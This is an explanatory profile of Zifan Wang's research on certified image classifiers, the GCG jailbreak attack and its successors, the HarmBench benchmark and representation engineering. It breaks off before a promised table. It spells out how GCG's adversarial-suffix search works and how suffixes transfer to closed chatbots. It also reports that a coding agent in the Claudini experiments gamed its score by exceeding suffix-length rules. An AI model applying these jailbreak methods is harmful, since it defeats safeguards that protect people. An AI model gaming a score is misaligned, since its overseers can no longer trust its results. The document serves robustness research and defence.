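# Zifan Wang's work on jailbreaks, representation engineering and red teaming of language models

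## Robust and explainable image classifiers, 2020 to 2023

Zifan Wang is a machine-learning researcher who works on adversarial robustness, which is how well a model holds up when someone deliberately alters its input to make it fail. His early papers are about image classifiers. From 2023 on, most are about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and how people can get harmful answers from them. He wrote nearly all of these papers with co-authors.

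Wang earned his first degree at the Beijing Institute of Technology and his doctorate in electrical and computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University. Anupam Datta and Matt Fredrikson advised his doctoral work, and he submitted his thesis, *On the Feature Alignment of Deep Vision Models*, in August 2023. By October 2023 he was at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. He then joined the Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab (SEAL), which Scale AI set up to work on evaluation and red teaming, which means testing a model or product by attacking it as an adversary would. At Meta he led the adversarial-robustness work in the April 2026 safety report on Muse Spark, a model for text, images, video and audio. Scientists at Meta Superintelligence Labs tested Muse Spark before its release, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI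 Model*.

### Basic terms

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps that use adjustable numbers, called weights, whose values are set during training. An image enters as a list of pixel values. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer computes new vectors from the old ones, and the vector of internal activations at a given layer and token is called a representation. A gradient gives, for each number the output depends on, the rate at which the output changes when that number rises slightly. Developers use gradients with respect to the weights to train a network, and an attacker can use gradients with respect to the input to find the small change that does the most damage.

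An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model give a wrong or forbidden output. In the standard illustration, adding noise too faint for a person to notice changes a classifier's label for a photo from "panda" to "gibbon".

The worry with language models is mostly about forbidden outputs. Developers use refusal training, which is fine-tuning that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a refusal-trained model to comply with a request it would normally decline. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of tested harmful requests that an attack gets the model to comply with.

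A white-box attacker has a model's weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker has only its outputs. An attack transfers if it was built on one model and also works on another, so an attacker can prepare an attack on a model with public weights and then try it on a closed one. An adaptive attack is adjusted to the particular defence under test. Many defences that look strong against other attacks turn out to be weak against adaptive ones.

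### Why robust classifiers are easier to explain

A classifier may label a photo "cat" because of the cat's face, or because of a blanket that cats often lay on in the training photos. Wang used the term feature alignment for cases where the classifier relies on pixels that a person would also use. In his thesis, he argues that feature alignment requires resistance to small perturbations, so explaining a model and making it robust are closely linked problems.

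Researchers usually explain an image classifier's output with feature attribution, which scores each pixel by its influence on that output. The simplest version, the saliency map, is the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels. These maps tend to look like static on ordinary classifiers and to highlight the object on robust ones. Other researchers had already noticed this, and one explanation was that robust models don't rely on the statistical patterns that imperceptible noise can disturb. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) gave a geometric explanation. "Normal" in the title refers to a normal vector, which is perpendicular to a surface.

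In a linear classifier with two classes, the decision boundary, where the label flips, is a flat plane, and the normal to that plane shows how much each pixel counts. The gradient points along this normal at every input, so a saliency map based on the gradient is a faithful explanation. A deep network with the common ReLU activation is linear only within separate regions of its input space. Its boundary consists of many flat pieces at different angles, and the gradient at a given image may be normal to a piece that lies elsewhere. The saliency map then describes a boundary that has little to do with that image.

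Steady gradients cure this. Suppose that within some distance of the image $x$ the gradient $g$ departs from $g(x)$ by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance. Let $x'$ be the nearest point on the boundary, within that distance, and $n$ the normal there. Then

$$\|n - g(x)\| \le \lambda \, \|x - x'\|.$$

Robust training pushes the boundary away from the data, which makes $\|x - x'\|$ larger. Because the right-hand side is a product, the result favours robust models only if $\lambda$ falls by a larger factor than the distance grows. Earlier work, including some of Wang's own from 2020, had tied robust predictions to steady gradients, but whether the product falls still has to be measured.

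Wang and colleagues measured the left-hand side on ResNet50, a widely used image network. Finding the exact nearest boundary point is computationally intractable, so they ran several attacks, kept the closest adversarial example, and compared the gradient there with the gradient at the original image. On ImageNet, a large labelled photo dataset, the distance between the two gradients was 8.48 for the ordinary network and between 0.41 and 2.25 for three robustly trained ones. Some of this large drop may come from robust networks having smaller gradients. Two vectors of unit length can be at most 2 apart, so the distance evidently reflects the gradients' size as well as their direction.

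A second test used 1,500 ImageNet photos on which people had drawn a box around the object. For saliency maps, the share of the attribution score inside the box was 0.47 on the ordinary network and 0.60 on a robust one. An overlap measure, which compares the area of positively scored pixels with the box, was 0.33 on both. The test therefore supports the paper's claim on the first measure but not the second, and according to the paper, some boxes miss relevant objects or include too much background. The paper's theory covers only attributions computed from end-to-end gradients.

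The same geometry led to a new method for networks without robust training. Integrated gradients, the established method, adds up gradients along a straight line from a reference image, usually all black, to the image being explained. Boundary-based integrated gradients starts the line at the nearest adversarial example instead, so the path crosses only boundary pieces close to the image. This raised the share of the score inside the box from 0.65 to 0.74 on the robust network and from 0.50 to 0.54 on the ordinary one. It also avoids a problem with integrated gradients, which assigns black pixels almost no score when the reference is black, even if the object is a black dog.

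For the thesis, Wang extended the test to several architectures and scored each model by how well its attributions matched the boxes. Accuracy was a poor predictor of this score. Ordinary networks with accuracies from 58.1% to 81.1% all scored close to 0.5, and under two of the three attribution methods a network with random weights scored about the same. Every robust model scored higher than every ordinary one. Among the robust models, the score also rose with robustness under two of the methods, though this trend is based on only four trained networks. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025), a later paper by other researchers, similarly found that a vision model's results on certain benchmarks of human-likeness are a good indicator of its robustness.

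Wang acknowledges in the thesis that robustness is not sufficient. Wang gave noisy pictures of an anchor to a provably robust network trained only on handwritten digits, and the network robustly classified them as 4, 6 and 9. Its guarantee covered small changes to an input but did not establish that the input was a digit.

### Certifying a prediction

The common way to harden a classifier is adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the network to label them correctly. Wang also worked on this, and his thesis includes a method for reducing the gap between robustness on training images and on new ones. But the only evidence for such a defence is that the attacks tried so far have failed, and a later attack may succeed. Certification provides a proof of robustness instead. A classifier $F$ is locally robust at $x$ with radius $\epsilon$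 if $F(x') = F(x)$ for every $x'$ with $\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon$, and a certifier is a procedure that confirms this without trying any attack.

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, built the certifier into the network. (Klas Leino, then also at Carnegie Mellon, was first author.) Their GloRo Nets rest on the Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. Let $j$ be the class with the highest score $f_j(x)$, and let $K_{ji}$ be the most by which the margin between $j$ and a rival class $i$ can change per unit of input change. The network returns $j$ only if

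$$f_j(x) \ge \max_{i \ne j}\,[\,f_i(x) + \epsilon K_{ji}\,].$$

Otherwise it abstains, and outputs the symbol ⊥ in place of a label.

Suppose the top class scores 5.0, the runner-up scores 3.0, and the margin between them can change by at most 4 per unit of input change. At radius 0.3, the margin can shrink by at most 1.2. Adding 1.2 to the runner-up's score gives 4.2, which is still below 5.0, so no perturbation of that size can change the label and the network certifies its answer. At radius 0.6, the bound is 2.4, which brings the runner-up to 5.4, so the network abstains. The threshold is radius 0.5, the margin of 2.0 divided by 4. Abstaining at radius 0.6 means only that this check cannot rule out an adversarial example, not that one exists.

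Certifying predictions this way requires a small $K$. GloRo Nets compute this limit for the whole network by multiplying together the most that each layer can stretch its input. On an ordinary network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, the result exceeds ten million, so no realistic margin is large enough to certify a prediction. GloRo Nets therefore treat ⊥ as an extra class during training, one that is never the right answer. This penalizes the network when its prediction is correct but can't be certified, so it learns to respond less sharply to changes in the input. This training reduced the CIFAR-10 limit to 15.8. Because the limit holds for all inputs, developers compute it once, and each later check takes very little computation.

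Leino and colleagues compared their networks with KW and BCP, the strongest earlier certified training methods, and with randomized smoothing. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input and gives a guarantee that holds only with high probability. The CIFAR-10 results at a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14) were as follows.

| Method | Accuracy on clean images | Correct and certified | Time to certify the test set |
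|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.7% | 0.0% | – |
| GloRo Net | 77.0% | 58.4% | 0.4 seconds |
| BCP | 65.7% | 51.3% | 5.8 seconds |
| KW | 60.1% | 50.9% | 2,515.6 seconds |
| Randomized smoothing | 74.1% | 64.2% | 36,845.5 seconds |

The speed made larger problems feasible. Wang and Leino later worked with Kai Hu, Andy Zou and others to redesign the layers so that their limits stay tight in deeper networks. The thesis reports the first deterministic certification on full ImageNet, covering 14.2% of test images at radius 1.0. That shows the method can scale, but certified accuracy was still far below the roughly 80% that good ordinary classifiers reached.

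A proof about a network also depends on correct code to apply it. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes three exploitable flaws in the GloRo implementation, two of them bugs and one caused by floating-point rounding. One of the bugs lets someone who chooses a model's initial weights make the certifier approve predictions that are not robust, even after robust training. The theorem still holds, but a user who downloads a model from a stranger may be wrong to trust the certificate.

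### The case for certification, and the trouble with text

By 2023 there was a substantial literature on certified defences, but few people used them. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) examined whether the effort made sense in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* Wang was one of four authors who contributed equally. The $\ell_p$ norms are a family of ways to measure the size of a perturbation, and an $\ell_p$ ball is the set of all inputs within a given distance of an image.

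The paper argues that adversarial examples lie outside the distribution of natural inputs, so better performance on natural inputs need not make models more robust to them. It also points out that the largest models at the time were still vulnerable, although some researchers had expected bigger models and more data to solve the problem.

A more awkward complaint is that the ball misrepresents real attackers, who are not limited to tiny perturbations and often cannot set every pixel as they please. Mangal and colleagues defend the ball as a minimum requirement, since a model that fails even there is unfit for security-critical use. They add that nobody can formally specify "means the same to a person". A second network could measure similarity, but an attacker could fool that network along with the classifier, and the certificate would then be worthless. These arguments answer the complaint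 about larger perturbations fairly well, but they do much less to address attackers who lack full control of the input.

The paper also addresses the worry that a certificate covers one input at a time and so reveals little about the model overall. It proves that if inputs with different true labels lie at least $2\epsilon$ apart, and the true label never changes within $\epsilon$ of a natural input, then the share of inputs that a model both classifies correctly and certifies is a lower bound on its accuracy against any attack within that radius, including attacks not yet invented. Accuracy measured against known attacks does not provide such a bound.

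The last objection is that robustness reduces accuracy. A well-known theoretical result shows a trade-off between the two, but it assumes overlapping classes, and the paper argues that robustness makes little sense where two identical inputs can have different correct labels. For separated classes, a result by Leino shows that some function is accurate, robust and certifiable by a simple Lipschitz check. But the same result suggests that learning such a function takes extra network capacity, and in the GloRo figures above, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls by almost nine percentage points.

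Several of the assumptions behind these guarantees do not hold for text prompts. Pixels can change by tiny amounts, but tokens are discrete, so the smallest possible edit changes a whole token. GCG, the 2023 attack on language models that Wang co-authored, appends a string of tokens to a harmful request. A person still reads the same request, followed by gibberish, but the new prompt is not within a small ball around the old one. Widening the ball does not solve this, because adding a single "not" can reverse what a prompt asks for, and a model should then respond differently.

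The architecture of language models is another obstacle. They rely on attention, which lets the vector for each token draw on the vectors for the others, and standard attention has no Lipschitz bound, so there is no finite $K$ to put into the GloRo rule. Their outputs are also a difficulty, because a harmful answer can be worded in countless ways, whereas a classifier picks one label from a fixed list. Mangal and colleagues suggested that transformers redesigned to have a Lipschitz bound might one day support certain security guarantees for language models, but the modified forms of attention available in 2023 had not yet beaten basic ResNets even on images.

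## The GCG attack of 2023 and its later record

In mid-2023 nobody had a certified defence for language models or a reliable automatic attack on refusal-trained ones. People wrote jailbreaks by hand, and attempts to find them by computer search had mostly failed. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023) introduced a search that worked. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) looks for a suffix, a string of tokens to add after a harmful request. Wang was the second of the paper's six authors, after Andy Zou and before Nicholas Carlini, Milad Nasr, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson.

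### How the search works

GCG does not aim at a complete harmful answer. Such an answer can take many forms, and a suffix tuned to one of them would be little use for other requests. The target is an affirmative opening instead: "Sure, here is", followed by a restatement of the request. A model that has started this way tends to carry on with the content. The restatement matters because a suffix could make a bare "Sure" more likely just by changing the subject. If $x_{1:n}$ is the whole prompt, suffix included, and $x^\star$ is the target opening of $H$ tokens, the loss is

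$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^\star_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}).$$

The lower the loss, the more likely the model is to begin its answer with those words.

The suffix in the main experiments had 20 positions. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that allows 640,000 single-token swaps at every step, far too many to try, so GCG uses the gradient to make a shortlist. A token enters the network as a vector with a one at that token's index and zeros elsewhere, and the attacker can take the gradient with respect to this vector as if tokens could vary continuously. This gradient estimates how the loss would change if each token in the vocabulary took the position.

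GCG uses gradients to estimate the 256 most promising tokens at each of the 20 positions, which gives 5,120 candidate swaps. These estimates are rough because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while a swap replaces a whole token. GCG therefore draws 512 candidates at random, runs the model on each to get the exact loss, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. Each step tests fewer than one in a thousand of the possible swaps, and the experiments ran for 500 steps.

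AutoPrompt, a method from 2020, works in nearly the same way, but it picks the position to change in advance and tests replacements only there, whereas GCG picks the best replacement from candidates across all positions.

To find one suffix that worked on many requests, Zou and colleagues summed the losses and gradients over the requests, and added a new request only when the suffix worked on the earlier ones. They also summed the losses and gradients over several models, which is straightforward if the models split text into the same tokens.

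### The results of 2023

The authors built AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful requests, to test the attack. The attack succeeds on a string only if the model reproduces it exactly, and on a request if the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply.

GCG got Vicuna-7B, an open chat model with weak safeguards, to produce 88% of the exact strings it tried, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt. A single universal suffix from either method worked on 98% of held-out harmful requests, so Vicuna was too easy a target to show a difference between them on this task. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had trained much more heavily for safety, GCG's universal suffix worked on 84% of held-out requests and AutoPrompt's on 35%. Oddly, GCG's success rate on this model was only 56% when it optimized a separate suffix for each request, so the individual searches evidently missed suffixes that would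 have worked for many requests.

The authors then tested suffixes optimized on Vicuna and Guanaco, another family of open chat models, against commercial models, using 388 new requests.

| Attack success rate | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
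| Ensemble of suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

In the ensemble row, an attack counts as a success if any of four suffixes worked. For PaLM-2, the researchers also checked eight answers to each prompt, so an attack on that model had up to 32 chances. Developers have since replaced all five models, and the figures describe only the chatbots of 2023.

### Explaining transfer

Transfer matters most for closed models because an attacker cannot run a gradient search on them. According to *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), no black-box method could generate universal jailbreaks that worked on large frontier models, so transfer was a major weakness.

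Zou and colleagues suspected that Vicuna's training data explained much of their success. Its developers had fine-tuned it on conversations with ChatGPT, which makes it partly a copy of GPT-3.5, and researchers already knew that attacks on image classifiers transfer easily between a model and its copies. If so, the low rates on GPT-4 and Claude 2 are weaker evidence of those models' robustness than they seem. Zou and colleagues proposed training similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 to see whether transfer improved. They found that suffixes from Llama models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs transferred better than others, but they averaged that result over a group of black-box models, so it does not show that copying Claude helps against Claude in particular.

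Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran a cleaner test on open models. They trained Qwen-2.5 7B to imitate Llama-3.1 8B, and did the same with two other pairs, using only the target's answers to harmless prompts. After this training, jailbreaks built on the imitator worked better on the target. They also compared 20 open models in pairs, measuring how far the same harmless prompts lay close together in both models' representation spaces. Pairs with high similarity on this measure never showed weak transfer. These results make the Vicuna explanation credible, though nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the test on GPT-3.5's representations.

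Similarity between two models cannot fully explain why suffixes transfer, because transfer can be stronger in one direction than the other. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), suffixes from Llama 3.2, the more heavily safety-trained model, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's worked on Llama. The strength of the suffix also matters, as Angell and colleagues found too.

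Some GCG suffixes work on many more requests than others. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) traced this difference to the last few tokens before the answer begins. GCG suffixes dominate the information that reaches those tokens, and the most universal suffixes dominate it most. Suppressing this effect at least halved attack success, with little loss of the model's usefulness. The mechanism explains why one suffix can work on many requests, but not why the same suffix works on a second model.

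The 2023 table may also overstate how well the suffixes transfer. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) optimized new suffixes on the same groups of open models and tried them on 13 open models. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little to GPT-4. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and one version of Starling-7B, the suffixes did not make attacks more successful on average. Suffixes optimized on the 7B version of Llama-2 failed even on the 13B version.

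The resistant models had all been trained with preference optimization, which uses judgements about which of two answers is better. Models trained only to imitate example answers were much more vulnerable. GPT-3.5 was still vulnerable despite preference optimization, which fits the idea that Vicuna was a special case. Results also varied widely between runs of the search. Zou and colleagues based their transfer table on three runs, so it is better evidence of what GCG could do than of what an attacker should have expected.

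### The lesson from computer vision, and the decision to publish

Zou and colleagues drew a pessimistic lesson from the history of image classifiers. After a decade of research, adversarial examples still worked on modern vision systems, and hardly anyone used the best defences, which need a lot of computation, lower the accuracy on ordinary inputs and protect only against narrowly defined attacks. The defences they cite include GloRo Nets, from Wang's earlier work. Detectors placed in front of a classifier had failed too, since an attacker can fool the detector and the classifier together. If language models follow the same pattern, refusal training will not be enough, because it tries to repair a finished model that can already produce harmful content. They suggested looking for "rigorous wholesale alternatives" and asked whether changes to pretraining could help.

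In one way, the comparison with vision understates how hard language models are to defend. Someone who attacks an image classifier must keep the picture looking the same, but a jailbreak may change the prompt in any way, because no wording should unlock a harmful answer. On the other hand, the authors admit that newer models in their table resisted better, and their reply depends on the Vicuna explanation. The vision record also covers attacks on a classifier alone, whereas a company that runs a chatbot can watch for repeated attempts and ban the account.

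Wang and his co-authors published the method in full, with code, arguing that it was simple, that similar techniques were already in the literature, and that any determined team would have found it. This argument is hard to dispute, since GCG differs little from AutoPrompt. They also judged that publication would add little harm for the time being, because handmade jailbreaks were already circulating widely, and they wanted people to understand the danger before giving language models more power to act on their own. Before publication they shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. They expected the companies to block the particular suffixes in the paper, but did not know whether anyone could fix the underlying weakness.

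### HarmBench and training against the attack

The paper left open whether developers could train a model to withstand such attacks without making it less capable. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) offered a first answer and a better benchmark for measuring resistance to attacks. Wang was the fifth of its twelve authors.

Mazeika and colleagues counted only 58 distinct behaviours in AdvBench, so many of the "held-out" requests probably had near-duplicates among the 25 used to optimise the suffix. The usual scoring method was also crude, counting an attack as successful if the answer contained no stock refusal phrase. When Mazeika and colleagues ran this check on random harmless paragraphs, it correctly marked them as failed attacks only 28.2% of the time.

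HarmBench has 510 behaviours: 200 are ordinary requests, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 refer to an accompanying passage and 110 refer to an image. For everything except copyright, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model classifies the answers, and its labels match human labels 93.2% of the time. It counts a clumsy attempt as a success, so that a model does not look safe merely because it is incompetent. Every tested model generates 512 tokens because, under the older scoring, differences in length alone had shifted success rates by up to 30%.

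HarmBench tested 18 attacks on 33 models. No attack succeeded against all the models, and every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. Within a model family, larger models were no more robust than smaller ones. GCG, when run directly on open models, had the highest average success rate of the text attacks, at 54.3%.

The 2023 results looked weaker on the new benchmark, however. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG's universal suffixes had a success rate of 84% on AdvBench but 20.0% on HarmBench's ordinary requests. Transferred suffixes got the June 2023 version of GPT-4 to comply with 22.5% of the text requests in the test set, compared with 20.9% without a suffix. On GPT-4 Turbo, the transferred suffixes had a success rate of 22.3%, compared with 37.6% for TAP, in which a second language model repeatedly rewords the request in plain language and tries it on the target.

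The training method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), teaches a model to refuse attack prompts generated with GCG. One full GCG attack on a 7B model took 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre GPU, so R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts throughout training instead of starting new attacks at every step. At each step it takes eight prompts from the pool, improves each with five steps of GCG against the current model, and then updates the model. From time to time it restarts a fifth of the pool for variety. The whole run took 16 hours on eight GPUs, while eight fresh attacks at each of the 500 training steps would have taken about a week.

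If $t$ is the affirmative opening that the attack prompt $x$ aims for, two of the losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}} = -\log\bigl(1 - f_\theta(t \mid x)\bigr), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}} = -\log f_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}} \mid x).$$

The first loss makes the affirmative opening less likely, and the second makes a fixed refusal more likely. A third loss, from ordinary fine-tuning on conversations, keeps the model useful.

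Zephyr 7B is the natural comparison because it starts from the same base model. PAIR, listed in the table, is another attack that uses a language model to reword requests.

| Attack success rate | Zephyr 7B | Zephyr 7B with R2D2 | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% | 32.5% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% | 9.3% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9.3% |

R2D2 nearly stopped the attack used in its training, but it did little against attacks in plain language, which Llama-2 resisted far better. Some of its gain also came from ordinary refusal training. Zephyr's developers had not trained it to avoid harmful answers, and it complied with 83.0% of ordinary harmful requests without any attack. R2D2 reduced that to 1.0%. The loss of ability was modest. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge, the R2D2 model scored 6.0 and a comparable Mistral model scored 6.5. Mazeika and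 colleagues suggested training against several different attacks at once. Some of these researchers, including Wang, later turned to a defence that changes a model's representations.

### GCG in 2025 and 2026

*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) calls GCG a standard benchmark for the safety of language models, and uses modified versions of GCG's loss for adaptive attacks on one defence. GCG itself has a mixed record as an attack on newer models.

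Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran GCG directly on three open models, with GPT-4o as the judge. The attack succeeded on 62.6% of AdvBench requests for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% for Llama-3.2-1B and 4.0% for GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. On requests for harmful code, the rate for GPT-OSS-20B was 12.3%. Tan and colleagues attribute the decline to model size, which is doubtful because the three models come from different developers and HarmBench showed no effect of size within a family. They also tested only about 20,000 swaps per suffix, compared with 256,000 in the original experiments, so a determined attacker could probably do better than 4.0%.

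Universal suffixes can also make a model comply but answer on a different subject, which the restated request was meant to prevent. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that a suffix had this effect on the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5, which wrote about subjects such as Marvel characters or fitness tips. Their answers scored below 0.05 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.28.

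An answer about fitness contains no refusal phrase, so the old scoring would count it as a successful attack. Tan and colleagues measured this error on Qwen2.5-0.5B, where the phrase check gave an attack success rate of 93.3% and GPT-4o gave 62.6%. Some newer work, including *SlotGCG* (2026), adds a GPT-4 judge after the phrase check.

Other successors are meant to need less computation than GCG or produce less strange text. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the exact gradient with a prediction from the model's representations, which saves a backward pass at each step. The attacker still has to test the candidates one by one, which Zou and colleagues say is by far the largest part of the work, so the possible saving is limited. Strange text is a weakness because a filter can look for it. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) uses guidance from a diffusion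 model to find suffixes that read coherently. Its search still chooses greedily, as GCG's does, and found no successful attacks when it chose at random instead.

In *Claudini*, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) used coding agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, to search for better attack algorithms. They gave the agents the code and results of 33 existing attacks and let them write and test new ones in a loop. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. On 40 held-out requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the best new algorithm got past the model 80% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the best existing one.

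In a second experiment, the agents practised on unrelated models, with random strings of tokens as the target output. Their best algorithms then succeeded every time against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta had hardened against prompt injection (attacks in which text from an outside source hijacks a model). The best earlier method, after automated tuning, succeeded 82% of the time. The attack only had to make the model print one fixed word, which is easier than getting a full harmful answer.

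Most of the improvement came from combining and tuning known methods. Opus 4.6 reached a best loss of 2.12 when it started with GCG alone and 0.12 when it had the whole library. One agent also began to game the score, for instance by making the suffix longer than the rules allowed, but this did not help on held-out targets.

In the same experiments, GCG ranked eighth of 33 older methods on random targets, with an average loss of 4.43, well ahead of AutoPrompt at 9.24. Automated tuning of GCG's settings lowered its loss to 3.26, close to the best untuned successor's 3.23. Some of the progress that later papers reported over GCG may therefore reflect poor default settings. The ranking is unfair to methods with features designed for jailbreaking, because Panfilov and colleagues removed most of those features to compare only the search algorithms.

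They argue that nobody should trust a new defence until it has survived an automated search of this kind. That is a reasonable minimum for defences that claim to withstand white-box attackers, since the agents needed no new ideas to beat the published attacks by a wide margin. The new algorithms all need gradients, so an attacker would still depend on transfer against a closed model.

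## Reading and changing a model's representations, from 2023

R2D2, the defence in HarmBench, trains a model on the text it should and should not produce. Wang also contributed to *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), which describes ways to find concepts such as honesty or harmfulness in a model's representations, the vectors inside the network, and then change them. Andy Zou was again the first author, and Wang was fourteenth of 21.

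Representation engineering (RepE) is a top-down approach that studies patterns across many neurons at once. The main alternative, mechanistic interpretability, works from the bottom up by tracing how neurons connect into circuits that perform particular tasks. Zou and colleagues object that finding a circuit takes a lot of manual work, and they doubt that circuits could fully explain a network even in principle. Some networks keep working after researchers remove whole layers, which is hard to explain if each task depends on a fixed circuit. RepE is quicker to apply because it doesn't trace individual connections, but finding a direction that tracks honesty does not explain how the network computes it.

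### Finding a concept

The reading method, Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT), is structured like brain imaging. Researchers first choose stimuli that should produce contrasting activity. For a concept such as truthfulness, they show the model statements that vary in truth and ask how much truthfulness each contains. For a behaviour such as honesty, they give the same instruction twice, once telling the model to be honest and once telling it to be dishonest.

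To study a concept, they then normally record the model's representation at the last token of the prompt. For a behaviour, they record the representations at every token of the answer, since the model has to keep up the behaviour throughout.

Finally, they pair the representations and subtract one from the other in each pair. If the two stimuli differ only in the concept, most of what they share cancels out. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which these differences vary most, and this first principal component is the reading vector $v$. The score of a new representation $R$ is the dot product $R^\top v$. Between 5 and 128 stimuli are usually enough. Finding the direction requires no labels, but the researchers used a few labelled examples to choose the layer and decide which end of the direction meant "true".

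They tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that invite common misconceptions. Under standard scoring, which takes the answer the model considers most probable, Llama-2-70B-Chat got 29.9% right. Choosing the answer with the highest truthfulness score raised this to 65.9–69.8%, depending on the stimuli. Zou and colleagues conclude that large models often give answers they represent as false, and call this dishonesty. That is a strong word for the result, since a misconception can be the most probable text simply because many people repeat it. But the gap does show that the representations contain information about truth that the model's most probable answer doesn't reflect.

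A reading vector can also track a concept close to the intended one. The honesty vector separated honest from dishonest answers with over 90% accuracy when the prompt told the model which kind to give. But the lie detector built from it also reacted when the model merely discussed the consequences of lying, and a similar detector for immorality reacted to "use the gun" in harmless text.

A direction that classifies examples accurately may not control the model's output either. In a test on how pleasant or unpleasant a situation is, logistic regression found the direction that classified examples best, but adding it hardly changed what the model wrote. The paper therefore recommends also testing a direction by strengthening it, removing it, or removing it and then restoring it.

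### Changing a concept

The simplest way to control a model is steering, which adds the reading vector to the model's representations as it runs. Steering uses the same vector for every input, whereas a contrast vector depends on the input. To compute a contrast vector, the researchers run the model on the input with two opposite prompts, such as requests for a truthful and an untruthful answer, and take the difference between the two representations. Changing one layer affects the later ones, so they work through the layers in order and compute a new vector at each. The contrast method takes more than three times the usual computation.

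Low-Rank Representation Adaptation (LoRRA) moves that cost into training. It fine-tunes small added matrices so that the model produces the shifted representations by itself. If $r$ is the original representation, $v^c$ the contrast vector and $v^r$ an optional reading vector, the training target is

$$r + \alpha v^c + \beta v^r,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of each. The loss is the distance between this target and the tuned model's representation. Developers can merge the matrices into the weights afterwards, so the finished model runs at almost its usual speed.

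Llama-2-13B-Chat scored 35.9% on TruthfulQA without control, and asking it to be truthful did not help. It scored 42.4% with a reading vector, 47.5% with LoRRA and 54.0% with contrast vectors. The best LAT score on the same model was 54.2%, so contrast vectors closed nearly all of the gap between what researchers could read from the model and what it answered.

The paper uses three operators to apply a vector. For example, the vector $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ has length 1. If it tracks harmfulness, so that a positive score means "harmful", a request with $R = (2, 1)$ has a score of $2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2$, and one with $R = (-2, -1)$ has a score of $-2$.

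| Operator | Formula | Result for (2, 1) | Result for (−2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear combination (addition) | $R + v$ | (2.6, 1.8), score 3 | (−1.4, −0.2), score −1 |
| Piece-wise | $R + \mathrm{sign}(R^\top v)\,v$ | (2.6, 1.8), score 3 | (−2.6, −1.8), score −3 |
| Projection | $R - \frac{R^\top v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\,v$ | (0.8, −0.6), score 0 | (−0.8, 0.6), score 0 |

Addition pushes both requests towards "harmful". At three times the strength, the harmless request would reach a score of 1, and the model might refuse it. Projection removes the concept. The piece-wise operator pushes each request further in the direction it already leans, which strengthens the model's judgement. It is only useful as a defence if the model still judges requests correctly during an attack, because it would strengthen a wrong judgement just as much.

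### Harmfulness under a jailbreak

To test whether a model still represents a request as harmful when a jailbreak is added, Zou and colleagues extracted a harmfulness vector from Vicuna-13B, using 64 harmful requests from AdvBench and 64 harmless ones from real chatbot conversations. The vector distinguished held-out harmful requests from harmless ones with more than 90% accuracy. They then added either a handwritten jailbreak, which worked about half the time, or a GCG suffix, which worked in the great majority of cases. The vector's accuracy stayed above 90% with both.

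Vicuna's representations still marked the request as harmful under the attack, so something other than the request looking harmless caused it to comply. One weakness of the test is that the harmful and harmless requests came from different sources, so the vector may partly track style. AdvBench also contains near-duplicates, which make its held-out requests easier to classify.

The researchers then used the vector to control the model and tested it on 500 new requests, half of them harmful. Each cell below gives the share of harmless requests that Vicuna followed, then the share of harmful requests it refused.

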